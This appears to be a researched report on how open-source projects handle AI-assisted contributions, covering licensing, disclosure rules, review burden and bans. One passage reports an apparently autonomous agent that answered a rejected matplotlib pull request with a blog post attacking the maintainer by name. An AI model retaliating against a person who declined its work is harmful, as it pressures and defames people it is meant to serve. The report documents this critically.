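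Asahi Linux is a volunteer project that makes Linux run on Apple's recent Mac computers. Its *Copyright policy* favoured permissive licenses, usually MIT, so that other projects could reuse the code. The main beneficiaries were the BSDs, a family of free operating systems that also use permissive licenses. In November 2026, the developers announced in their *Progress Report* (2026) that they were moving all their repositories to the GPL, version 2 or later, and would release future code only under strong copyleft licenses.

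The announcement, which Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes at length, describes several attempts to take over the developers' work, replace the project and make money from Linux on Macs. In extreme cases, people had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal repositories and published it either without attribution or "lazily rewritten with LLM assistance to obfuscate its origin". The developers also blamed AI companies' demand for training data, and concluded that permissive licensing was no longer viable for them. The news site It's FOSS believes this is the first time a major project has adopted copyleft specifically because of AI-assisted laundering.

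Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) compares Asahi's decision to one made in 2002 by the developers of Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux. They moved from MIT to the LGPL because they were concerned about proprietary versions. By mid-November the Asahi developers had started the change but not finished it.

The GPL protects code against an independent rewrite no better than MIT does, because both licenses bind only people who use the author's protected expression. The GPL is more useful against superficial rewrites. Someone who has a model rename the variables and shuffle the functions of an Asahi driver has probably made a derivative work. The GPL, unlike MIT, requires that person to give customers the source code, where Asahi's developers could look for their own work. The announcement describes this kind of rewriting, so the new license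 fits Asahi's complaint better than it would fit a case like chardet's.

The MIT license does not allow anyone to publish copied code without the notice, so the developers were wrong to write that it explicitly allows what had happened to them. They could already have objected to the missing notice, and the GPL will not make people who ignore license terms any easier to catch. But a business has more to lose under the GPL, and might risk a complaint about a missing notice more readily than a demand to publish its product's source.

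Asahi's switch to the GPL does not stop anyone from building on the last versions it published under MIT, although those will lose value as Apple releases new machines. The GPL also does little to restrict AI training if courts treat training as fair use. The change also burdens some people who did nothing wrong. OpenBSD's support for Apple's machines relies on m1n1, the small program Asahi's developers wrote to start other operating systems on a Mac, and people in the BSD community have criticised the change.

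## Disclosure and human responsibility

Blanchard published a log of his sessions with Claude, so chardet's critics could check which old files the model had read. Most contributors publish no such log, so maintainers have to rely on what contributors tell them about how a patch was made.

Open-source projects may require contributors to take responsibility for their code, to understand it, or to disclose whether AI helped write it. Discussions of AI policy often conflate these demands, but a contributor can meet any one without the others. For example, she can sign off on a function she cannot explain, explain every line of a function without mentioning that a model wrote it, or disclose that a model wrote all of her code while admitting that she doesn't understand it.

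### How often projects make each demand

Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues read, 189 (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, which covers understanding, reviewing and testing the change and answering questions about it. Disclosure is mandatory in 137 (48.8%) and explicitly optional in 13 (4.6%), and the other 131 give no guidance on it. Only 122 (43.4%) state that contributors are accountable, but none releases them from accountability. The rest probably leave it unstated because anyone who signs the DCO is already responsible for their patch.

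Maintainers can check some of these things much more easily than others. They can see whose name is on a commit, but the name is of little use if that person disappears after the merge. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, worried in a social media post that people who submit large amounts of generated code will be unable to maintain it, because they did not write it and probably don't understand it.

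A reviewer can test a contributor's understanding by asking questions, but this works less well if the contributor pastes them into a chatbot and sends back the answers. That is probably one reason more than a quarter of the policies forbid AI-written communication. Disclosure is the hardest to check, because a reviewer usually cannot reliably tell whether a model wrote a given function.

### The Linux kernel's rule

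The kernel's rule grew out of a patch that did not disclose its use of AI. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the kernel's stable releases, told a conference that a language model had written one of his changes in Linux 6.15, including its description. He had reviewed and tested it. Steven Rostedt, who had accepted the change, did not know this at the time and said he would have examined it more thoroughly if he had known.

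Levin then proposed formal guidance. He first declared AI use with the tag Co-developed-by, which normally credits a human co-author. LWN, a news site that covers the kernel, reports that another developer, David Hildenbrand, suggested a new tag such as Assisted-by. Developers disagreed about how much AI help should require a declaration. Levin asked whether code completion counted, and Rostedt proposed requiring disclosure whenever AI creates an algorithm.

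Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final word on it, argued that the rule should cover all tools rather than single out AI, because kernel developers had long used scripts to rewrite code (Torvalds, 2025). He wanted developers to say when a tool had helped with a patch and explain how they had used it. In January 2026, he added that people who send slop will never label it, and that "the documentation is for good actors" (Torvalds, 2026).

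In December 2025 the Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of leading kernel developers, reached a consensus. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, Levin promised to write it down without committing to enforce it. Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, put the text in the kernel's top-level introduction, but Corbet persuaded him to move it to a separate document, which shipped with Linux 7.0.

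Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the patch must review all generated code, check its license and take full responsibility. The current version also requires an assistant that finds a bug to leave the reporting to its user and send nothing itself. Kernel developers have kept these rules on responsibility but have repeatedly rewritten the one on disclosure.

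### From a model's name to no tag

The original tag named the AI tool, the model version, and any specialised programs that had analysed the code, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Coccinelle and Sparse are analysis tools that predate language models. Contributors were to leave out ordinary compilers and editors. The first text said that contributions "should" carry the tag. Under *[PATCH] docs*, a March 2026 addition to the guide for submitters, contributors "need to acknowledge" advanced coding tools, and failure to do so "may impede the acceptance" of their work.

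On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the tool and model names with the single word "LLM". He argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Theodore Ts'o, in a message that Carvalho Chehab (2026) quoted in reply, pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public.

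Brauner's argument about advertising was stronger than his argument about information. A model's name could matter later if that model turned out to copy licensed code. But kernel developers mostly wanted to know what the model had done, which its name did not show. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding notes such as "[design, codegen, tests]". Corbet was nervous about applying Brauner's patch without a consensus, and told the kernel's technical advisory board that at least one maintainer was already stripping the tags from patches. By early September the shorter tag was in the kernel's documentation.

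Jeff Layton had meanwhile proposed dropping the tag. He argued that many contributors did not use it and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, answered in an exchange that Koolstra (2026) quotes: "Then let's move to get people to follow it." He did not care which model people named and wanted only a signal that they had used one.

By October, Levin was proposing to remove the requirement he had written, and Kroah-Hartman supported him. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 through its seventh test release carried the tag, while developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are necessary even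 if some people disregard them. Torvalds sarcastically suggested banning compilers too, so that developers would have to prove their understanding by writing assembly code. By early November, the requirement was no longer in the documentation.

The headline of Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) overstates the change. The developers abolished a uniform label that software could count, but under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should still be open about where their code came from. They should name the tools, identify the affected parts and, if a short set of prompts produced most of the code, include those prompts. This information can go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

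### Where and how to declare

Other projects have no common practice either. Policies that specify where to disclose AI use usually name the pull request description (68 mentions) or the commit message (28). FreeCAD, a computer-aided design program, requires both. The most frequent requirement is a description of how the contributor used AI (56 mentions), followed by the agent's name (40) and the extent of use (16). Only nine mentions concern the model version, so the kernel's original tag was unusually detailed.

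Some projects forbid AI-use labels that others require. Many coding agents add a Co-authored-by line to each commit by default. The maintainers of Apache Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, accept that line as disclosure. The maintainers of requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, tell contributors to delete AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". Kubernetes contributors must disclose their use of AI but may not list it as a co-author or add an Assisted-by line, according to an LWN article that Pinchart quoted during the kernel debate.

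A project can ban these co-author lines and still require disclosure. A co-author line credits the model in the same form as a person, although a model cannot take responsibility for later bugs or be sued. Contributors can instead disclose their use of AI in the pull request description, which informs the reviewer without crediting the model as an author. However, that description stays on the hosting site and may be lost if the project moves, whereas a commit message stays in every copy of the repository.

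### The case for disclosure, tested

Supporters argue first that disclosure helps reviewers decide where to look. Rostedt's reaction to Levin's patch illustrates this. Reviewers read a trusted, experienced colleague's work less suspiciously, partly because they assume the colleague wrote it. OpenClaw's maintainers, who welcome AI-written pull requests to their agent software, give the same reason for requiring disclosure.

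Torvalds replied that a developer's tools reveal little about his competence. That is true when comparing developers, but the same developer may know less about code he accepted from a model than about code he wrote. How much less depends on how he worked, so a reviewer learns little from the word "LLM" alone. In the kernel thread, one developer proposed notes ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner (2026) answered that subsystems, the parts of the kernel with their own maintainers, could require such detail where they needed it.

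Disclosure might also help people who audit the code years later. If a court ruled that some model output infringed copyright, maintainers with good records would know which commits to examine first. In the kernel thread on simplifying attribution, a developer similarly argued that it would be useful to know if AI-generated patches caused far more bugs. Critics replied that many people omit the tag, and he answered that some information is better than none.

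Partial records help with a copyright search because they identify some of the commits to scan, although untagged commits may also have problems. They are less reliable for comparing the quality of AI-assisted commits with that of other commits. Suppose 40% of commits are AI-assisted, contributors tag a quarter of these, and bugs appear in 6% of AI-assisted commits and 3% of the others. A third of the untagged commits would then be AI-assisted, and 4% of the untagged commits would contain a bug. An auditor would find tagged commits 1.5 times as likely to contain a bug as untagged ones, when AI-assisted commits are actually twice as likely to contain one as the others. The error could be larger if contributors who tag honestly are also more careful.

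*Corporate Linux* (2026), from the blog LPAR, argues that moving declarations into cover letters will make such audits impossible, and that companies could escape the GPL because nobody could tell which parts of Linux humans wrote. Audits would take much more work, but an auditor could still find the cover letters in the kernel's public mailing list archives. The claim about the GPL is exaggerated, because Linux contains decades of human-written code.

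Researchers who count the traces of agents would benefit too, but that is a weak reason to impose a duty on volunteers.

The main objection to disclosure is that it can hurt honest contributors. If reviewers treat declared AI patches as inferior, contributors have a reason to keep quiet, as someone pointed out in reply to Corbet's post. The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, try to reverse this incentive by promising no penalty for using AI but rejecting pull requests that they suspect of concealing it. Their suspicions can be wrong, though, and a contributor whose writing resembles a model's can't easily prove that she didn't use one.

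A disclosure rule may also do little about the worst contributions. If Torvalds is right that people who send slop will never label it, a reviewer learns little from a missing label.

The other difficulty is deciding how much AI use requires disclosure. Many maintainers require it only for "significant" or "substantial" use, which honest people may interpret differently. The developers of Godot, a game engine, are more precise and presume that changes under 15 lines are trivial. A line count is easy to apply, but a model can introduce a serious bug in one line and write fifty lines of harmless boilerplate. The developers of Kornia, a computer vision library, ask contributors to choose between human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. This is probably more practical because the developers promise not to punish anyone for misjudging the boundary between the last two.

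### One patch under three rules

Suppose a contributor adds public holidays to the date library. As she types a list of month names, autocomplete finishes it. A chat model writes her a thirty-line function that calculates the date of Easter. Then she has a coding agent write and run the tests, and the agent commits the result with its usual Co-authored-by line. The library's maintainer could adopt the rules of the Linux kernel, RustPython (a version of Python written in Rust) or requests.

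| Part of the patch | Linux kernel | RustPython | requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month names (autocomplete) | No declaration needed for trivial completion | She must declare it | She may submit it |
| Easter function (chat model) | She should declare the tool and the prompt | She must declare it | She may submit it |
| Tests (agent) | She should declare them; the agent may not sign off or send the patch | She must declare them | She may submit them, since she supervised the agent |
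| Co-authored-by line | Not the place for a declaration | She must replace it with an Assisted-by line naming the agent and model | She must delete it |

RustPython has the strictest disclosure rule. It covers AI use "in any form" and requires contributors to state which tool they used, and how much, in both the pull request and the commit messages. A contributor who left the agent's default settings unchanged would break the rules of both RustPython and the requests library without intending to.

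The maintainer cannot tell from any of this whether the Easter function is right. The usual formula divides the year by 19 and keeps the remainder, because the moon's phases fall on nearly the same dates every 19 years, and then performs about ten more steps that look arbitrary. The contributor can check that the function gives 31 March for 2024 and 20 April for 2025. She should also be able to explain the 19 if the maintainer asks, and kernel contributors must be ready to defend everything they submit. Someone who copied the formula from an old astronomy book would face the same question, so requiring contributors to understand their code works whether or not anyone discloses AI use.

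### The split at GZDoom

Disclosure rules depend on contributors declaring their use of AI to a maintainer who can then refuse the patch. At GZDoom, a modern version of the engine behind the 1993 game *Doom*, the person using AI was the project's leader, Christoph Oelckers. In October 2025, other contributors objected that he had added code from ChatGPT to check whether a Linux desktop was using a dark theme. He defended using AI for routine code unrelated to the game itself, and told people who disliked how he ran the project that they were free to fork it (continue from a copy under their own control).

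Many of GZDoom's developers left to make their own version, UZDoom, and the open-source license let them take the whole program with them. AI-generated code triggered the split, but they also had older complaints about Oelckers's management, so the split is poor evidence that a few generated lines can break up a healthy project. An earlier declaration would have told the other developers about the code but given them no power to keep it out.

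## Review burden and low-quality AI contributions

Maintainers still have to read a patch even when the contributor has honestly described how she made it. Coding agents have made patches quicker to write but not to review, and the number of patches has grown. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers across the site merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month in 2026.

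Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-quality AI-generated submissions that take more effort to review than they are worth. Whether a submission is worth reviewing depends on how many of the other submissions are good.

### When a review pays

Suppose each review takes r hours, each merged change saves the maintainers S hours of their own work, and a share p of submissions is good enough to merge. Reviewing n submissions then takes n × r hours and saves n × p × S hours, so the maintainers save time overall only if p is greater than r / S.

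If a review takes 30 minutes and a merged change saves five hours, at least one submission in ten must be good for maintainers to break even on time. A hundred submissions take 50 hours to review, and ten good ones save 50 hours. If only five are good, the maintainers lose 25 hours.

Coding agents lower p, because people can send a plausible patch without first learning the project. They also lower S, because the maintainer could ask an agent for the same change himself. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, software for running queries on large datasets. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), he complains that his review comments often get replies within minutes that look like unedited AI output. He can talk to a model himself, so doing it through another person only adds work. If S falls from five hours to one, half of all submissions must be good to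 justify reading them.

Maintainers can recover some time by rejecting submissions quickly. Suppose five submissions in a hundred are good, and a maintainer looks at each for three minutes and discards 80 of the bad ones. He spends five hours on this first look and ten hours reviewing the other 20, and the five good submissions save him 25 hours of work. If he also discards two of the good ones by mistake, the other three save him only 15 hours, and he roughly breaks even. So a quick rejection has to be fairly accurate, and much of what a maintainer can learn in three minutes is about the sender.

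### How far the load has grown

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, measured changes in pull requests to 294 widely used projects. They fitted a statistical model to weekly activity in 2023 and 2024 and compared its projection for 2025 with what happened. Contributors opened 6.8% more pull requests than projected, about 520 extra a week. The share that maintainers merged was about 1% lower than projected. Among people who contributed to a project only once, the merged share was 18% lower, or nine percentage points below the projected rate of roughly half.

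The title compares slop to a DDoS attack, in which a flood of traffic disables a server. That comparison fits the 2025 averages poorly, since repeat contributors opened nearly all the extra pull requests, and one-time contributors opened only about 25 of the extra ones a week. The study also has no comparison group, so the model would attribute the effects of anything else that changed in 2025 to AI. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024, they found no effect on pull requests, which makes a chance result less likely.

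Their data end in December 2025, and some projects came under much more pressure after that. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). Between June and October, the monthly number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

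Respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey, which Red Hat funded, estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were slop (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). If most of the rest were good, reviewing would still be well worthwhile under the break-even rule. But the share of slop varies greatly between projects. Zorz reports that slop is heaviest on the largest projects, whose maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. The rule also assumes that maintainers have enough time for every worthwhile review, but a volunteer with two free hours a week can do only four half-hour reviews.

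### Pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, by Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), gives the most detailed count. They searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After they removed 173 false matches by hand, 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories remained. About 42% came from two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers library for running AI models (454) and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs (291).

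Contributors opened a handful of these pull requests a month until the middle of 2025. The monthly number reached 62 in January 2026, peaked at 342 in May, and was still 335 in July, when the data end. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786, or 0.6%, and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. Two-thirds linked to an existing issue (a bug report or request in the project's tracker), but only 13.9% disclosed the use of AI from the start.

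The median flagged pull request changed 37 lines in two files, about the size of an ordinary pull request before AI tools. The burden comes mainly from the number of flagged pull requests and from a few very large ones, which raise the average to nearly 1,800 lines.

Maintainers gave no reason for flagging 439 of the 1,779 pull requests that the researchers could still examine. That is about a quarter, though the paper describes it as most. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439, and in the other projects maintainers left only about one in ten unexplained. The most common stated reason was a breach of the project's AI policy (141 cases), followed by changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122). In 117 cases the only reason given was that the pull request looked AI-generated. Maintainers cited a failed build or missing evidence of testing in at most 109 cases, so stricter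 automated checks would probably have stopped only a small share of the flagged pull requests.

Maintainers rarely merge something they have just labelled slop, so selecting submissions by that label nearly guarantees the 0.6% merge rate. The figure doesn't show how often maintainers merge AI-generated code in general, because the sample excludes good patches written by models. Raskin and colleagues compare it with an older study in which projects merged about 85% of their pull requests, but that study covered all kinds of submissions, so the difference mostly reflects the selection by label.

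The count of 76 affected repositories is a minimum. DataFusion's maintainers, for example, label some contributors "Prolific Author", a phrase the search would miss. Many other maintainers use no label or delete the worst submissions. Part of the increase may come from the word "slop" becoming more common. The sample may also include clumsy work that people wrote themselves, since 4.1% of the flagged authors protested and some of them denied using AI.

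### The Node.js change and the matplotlib agent

Two disputes in early 2026 shaped opinion more than any statistic did. The first was over a 19,000-line change to Node.js that Matteo Collina, a member of the project's steering committee, submitted in January. It added a virtual file system, which lets a program load files from memory as if they were on disk. Collina wrote in his newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland, that he had designed the architecture, left repetitive work to Claude Code, and checked every line. He said the feature would not have happened without AI.

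Fedor Indutny, another long-standing contributor, started the petition *No AI code in Node.js Core* to ask the committee to vote against allowing AI-assisted development. Its copy on Change.org has 167 signatures. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js, had a legal opinion that AI-assisted changes do not violate the Developer Certificate of Origin, but Indutny considered the legal question a small part of the problem. He argued that millions of servers depend on code that people had carefully written by hand, and that reviewers should be able to reproduce generated code without paying for a model.

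The argument about reproducing code is weak, since reviewers have never needed to reproduce how a colleague arrived at a patch. The size of the change is a stronger objection. At 400 lines an hour, which is brisk for careful reading, one reviewer would need nearly 48 hours. Collina's checking lowers the risk of errors, but it doesn't shorten the work for anyone else trying to understand the code. Node Weekly (2026) summarised the comments on Reddit as largely in favour of AI but against pull requests of more than 10,000 lines. As of May, the committee was still expected to vote on a policy that would decide whether the change is accepted (InfoQ, 2026), and it is unclear whether that vote has taken place.

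The second dispute began in February, when an account called crabby-rathbun sent the plotting library matplotlib a minor speed improvement (Willison, 2026). It addressed a task labelled "Good first issue", which PC Gamer reports was open only to human contributors. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The account, apparently operated by an AI agent, responded with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping.

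The patch may have been fine, but its quality mattered little. Maintainers use that label for easy tasks they leave for people who want to learn the project. An experienced maintainer could often do such a task faster than they could review someone else's attempt. In the break-even rule, S is close to zero, and the benefit comes from someone learning the project.

Shortly afterwards, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that nobody had yet claimed the account, and that the news site Ars Technica had attributed words to him that he never wrote. Ars Technica withdrew the article. 404 Media, which covered the withdrawal, warned that people exaggerate what such agents do on their own, so a person may have prompted the attack. Retaliation is probably rare, since few of the flagged authors in Raskin and colleagues' sample protested. Still, a maintainer who has read about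 Shambaugh has one more reason to close a pull request without comment.

### What projects threaten to do

In their 281 policies, Hora and colleagues found 188 measures against slop, which they sorted into ten kinds.

| Measure | Count | Share of the 188 | A project that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% | rqlite (database) |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% | OBS Studio (video streaming) |
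| Bar autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | Zed (code editor) |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% | Mypy (checker for Python code) |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% | Docusaurus (documentation websites) |
| Give agents instructions | 4 | 2.1% | llama.cpp (runs language models locally) |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% | Vitest (software testing) |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | Kilo Code (coding agent) |
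| Stop accepting outside pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | PocketBase (database and server) |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | 1.6% | Ghostty (terminal program) |

The percentages are shares of the measures, and many policies contain no measures. Closing without review appears in at most a third of the 281 policies, banning in about 14%, and a bar on autonomous agents in about 9%. The counts cover only what maintainers have written down, which may differ from what they do.

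Some measures depend on the agent's cooperation. The maintainers of llama.cpp tell any autonomous agent that reads their guidelines to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This takes little effort and may stop some agents, but a user can tell an agent to ignore the instruction. Vitest's maintainers instead label fully AI-generated submissions "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds.

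### Vouching and limits

In January 2026, Ghostty's maintainers announced permanent bans for people who submit bad AI-generated code, RedMonk reported. The project's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, then published Vouch, a tool that lets maintainers vet contributors before reviewing their code. Newcomers first describe in their own words what they want to change. If a maintainer is satisfied, he adds them to a list of trusted users, and software can automatically close pull requests from anyone not on the list.

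Vouching saves reviewers time because reading a paragraph from a stranger takes much less time than reading her patch. The system can also list denounced users. Ghostty's maintainers publish their list and invite other projects to consult it, so a mistaken denunciation could harm someone's standing in those projects too. That risk is serious when a maintainer's only evidence may be that something "looks AI".

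GitHub has added a simpler control. Since June 2026, maintainers have been able to cap how many pull requests a person without write access (permission to change the project's code directly) can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Someone who reaches the cap cannot open another until one is closed or merged. Drafts do not count, but pull requests opened by an agent count towards its user's cap. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub let organisations set one cap for all their repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). A separate setting, added in February, lets maintainers turn off pull requests altogether.

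A cap on pull requests per contributor makes prolific contributors choose their best work, so they do some of the judging themselves. But it does little when many people each send one patch. Click's 291 flagged pull requests came from 256 authors, and Transformers' 454 came from 298, so a cap of three would have stopped few of them. A cap in one repository also does not affect someone who sends one pull request to each of several hundred repositories. GitHub says it is exploring ways to close this gap.

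### Evidence of effect

Few people have measured whether any of this works. GitHub quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, who says the limits have made the team want to review pull requests again. It also quotes a pleased maintainer of the package manager Homebrew. GitHub chose these endorsements for its own announcement, though they come from people with first-hand experience.

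The evidence from DataFusion is better because Lamb also reports what did not improve. The project's maintainers limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests each, began declining work from unsupervised agents, and closed neglected submissions faster. Automated tests had been using computing time supplied by DataFusion's host, the Apache Software Foundation, and on some days in the autumn they waited more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved the tests to contributors' own copies of the project, where they use the contributors' allowance, and waits on DataFusion's side are back to minutes.

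That is the clearest success, and it saved machine time. In early December the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and Lamb expects it to keep climbing. The backlog might have grown faster without the limits, but there is no similar project without them to compare it with.

Lamb also began asking for changes far more often, even on pull requests that other reviewers had approved, because some maintainers now seem to approve whatever a coding agent has approved. One submission shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 after several rounds of review. The extra review improved the code but took more of the reviewers' time, which was already scarce.

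Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which remedies they would be likely to adopt. Stricter automated checks were the most popular, at 73%, followed by refusing to review submissions with obvious warning signs, at 71%. Only 39% said they would be likely to base trust on verified identity or an endorsement, as vouching does. These are stated intentions, and respondents may have favoured the remedies that are easiest to set up.

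In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that restricting outsiders reduces the volume of submissions but does not solve the problem of trust. He cites the backdoor hidden in the compression tool xz and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through published software packages. In both cases, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that projects already trusted. Restrictions meant to keep out low-quality AI contributions were never intended to catch such attacks, so his argument is more a warning to keep checking trusted contributors' work than an objection to the restrictions.

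### What newcomers lose

Judging unfamiliar contributors by their record is quicker than reviewing their code, but honest newcomers have no record. Maintainers cited the contributor's profile in 82 of the cases that Raskin and colleagues examined. Typical warning signs were a new account or a burst of activity, which a student in her first week on GitHub could also show.

In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), a programmer who blogs as Neil describes three pull requests sent to his project by someone with almost no recent activity on GitHub. They made harmless, correct fixes to spelling and grammar in code comments. Neil concluded that the sender wanted to fill out a GitHub profile that employers might look at. He closed all three without comment, and concedes that this may have been unreasonable.

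He could have declined them without guessing at the motive, since fixing a typo in a comment helps a project very little. But people have often started contributing with such small fixes, and a real beginner in the same position would have learned only that the project did not want her.

The break-even rule ignores the work that newcomers may do later. Suppose one newcomer in a hundred stays and eventually gives the project 200 hours of work. Each first pull request is then worth two hours on average, four times as long as a half-hour review, even if the patch itself is useless. Lamb used to review on roughly this basis. He gave priority to new contributors because the project needed people who could write code, and because he saw teaching them as an investment in the community. If agents now bring in ten times as many newcomers but no more of them stay, each first pull request is worth only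 12 minutes on average, less than the half hour it takes to review.

He now gives priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers, but is confident that motivated ones will find a way. He also argues that favouring strangers had been unfair to regular contributors, who sometimes waited weeks for him. He thinks open source matters less than it did as a way to learn programming, since AI tools now teach it faster than overworked maintainers can.

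The point about regular contributors is strong, because the time maintainers spent on newcomers reduced the time they had for regulars. The point about teaching is weaker. A model can teach someone Rust, the language DataFusion is written in, but a project also needs people who know its history and will take responsibility for its decisions. In most widely used projects a few people do most of the work, and someone will eventually have to replace them. Afroz and colleagues call this a sustainability trap, in which maintainers protect their reviewing time now by closing the routes by which future maintainers join. Their data do not yet show projects running short of maintainers as a result, but they do show that one-time contributors' chances of a merge had already fallen in 2025, before many of the new restrictions existed.

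On a mailing list that Afroz and colleagues studied, one mentor recalled that beginners' patches used to show what had confused them and which design decisions they had struggled with. AI-written patches hide those signs, so the mentor no longer knows what to teach, and more reviewing time would not solve this. Another mentor said that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots". Zig's developers, who also treat reviewing as an investment in people, ban AI-written contributions partly for this reason.

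Some of these restrictions are easier on beginners than others. A rule based on account age shuts out newcomers for a year whatever they do, and GitHub is considering account age as one of the signals that would automatically exempt people from its limits. Newcomers can explain the problem first, or satisfy Lamb's preference for people who use the software, on the day they arrive. For example, a student whose timetable program crashed on 29 February can tell the date library's maintainer what she was doing when it failed, and he can check her description before he reads any code.

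## Refusing AI on grounds of community and ethics, and whether a ban can hold

Some developers would refuse AI-generated patches even if every patch worked and nobody else had a claim to the code. Zig's developers review patches partly to find and train future colleagues, and they think generated patches defeat that purpose. The developers of Servo, an experimental browser engine, also object to the energy AI consumes and to how companies build it.

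### Betting on the contributor

Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, makes the community argument most fully in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). He admits that maintainers could often write a change faster than they could help a stranger finish it. Zig's developers help strangers anyway, because most of a contributor's value comes later, once she knows the code and the team trusts her. Cro cites the poker saying "you play the person, not the cards". One of his examples is Ryan Liptak, whose contributions let Zig users set a Windows program's icon.

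Zig now receives far more pull requests than its core developers can handle, so they have to choose whom to help. Cro considers people who rely on a model a bad bet. Their patches often did not compile, and some newcomers' first pull requests were 10,000 lines long. Others denied using a model, then repeated its mistakes when answering reviewers' questions. He accepts that someone could use a model well, but sees no reason to take the risk while many other people are offering to contribute.

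Cro's argument depends on how AI users compare with other newcomers, which is hard for maintainers to judge. They mostly notice AI when someone has used it badly. A newcomer who used it carefully and didn't mention it looks like any other promising newcomer, so AI users are probably more promising than they seem to Zig's reviewers. There may also be fewer people who don't use AI as the tools become routine.

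Godot's developers (2026) are more concerned with AI's effect on reviewers. Reviewing is tedious, but volunteers find it rewarding when they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer. The developers find it demoralising to write comments for a model, which does not learn from them. They announced that contributors may use AI only for minor help, such as code completion, and that newcomers (those with three or fewer merged pull requests) need permission before attempting new features or major restructuring.

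A person using a model can learn from a review even if the model doesn't. A student who reads a comment about leap years, understands it and then asks a model to make the change has learned what the reviewer wanted to teach. Godot's argument is much stronger against people who paste the comment into a chatbot and send back the answer.

The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, also want to train newcomers, but they allow AI. According to LLVM's policy, each new contributor receives an automatic greeting, and maintainers should spend time helping newcomers learn. If a submission appears to break the policy, the maintainer can paste a standard reply asking its author to show why it deserves a review. Neither LLVM nor Zig appears to have published figures on how many newcomers stay, which would be the best test of the two approaches.

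In Debian, supporters of Proposal A, the strictest ban on the August ballot, argued that newcomers who depend on a model never learn how Debian works and so can't replace developers who burn out. Proposal G's supporters argued that it is unfair, and erodes trust, when one member gains from generating material while other members do the extra checking.

The usual reply is that AI is just another tool. The text that won at Debian reflects this view and holds all work to the same standards, however it was produced. This answers worries about quality well, since a wrong leap-year calculation is equally wrong whoever wrote it. It doesn't answer Cro, who judges the contributor more than the patch, or people who object to how companies made the tool.

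Proposal G's supporters partly agreed that Debian should not dictate its members' tools. They argued that a developer who takes bad advice from a model deals with it herself, whereas other members have to check generated output. But if a contributor has tested and understood a generated patch, it may take no more work to review than one written by hand, so this argument supports a ban mainly if few contributors do this.

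### Energy, labor and the companies' conduct

Servo's contribution rules give ethical reasons alongside practical ones. The developers object that AI tools use an unreasonable amount of energy and water, that companies heavily exploit workers to build the models, and that employers use the tools to justify layoffs. They do not want to perpetuate these harms "even if only indirectly".

Supporters of Debian's Proposal H argued that global use of language models speeds up the destruction of the planet that all of Debian's users live on. They condemned the use of the models but not the people who use them.

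The best reply is that one developer's use adds little to energy demand. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a 50-watt laptop uses in 17 seconds. That figure leaves out training, and a coding agent makes many requests, often much longer ones. If a session used 200 times as much energy, it would need 48 watt-hours, about what the laptop uses in an hour. A developer could easily save more energy by changing how she travels.

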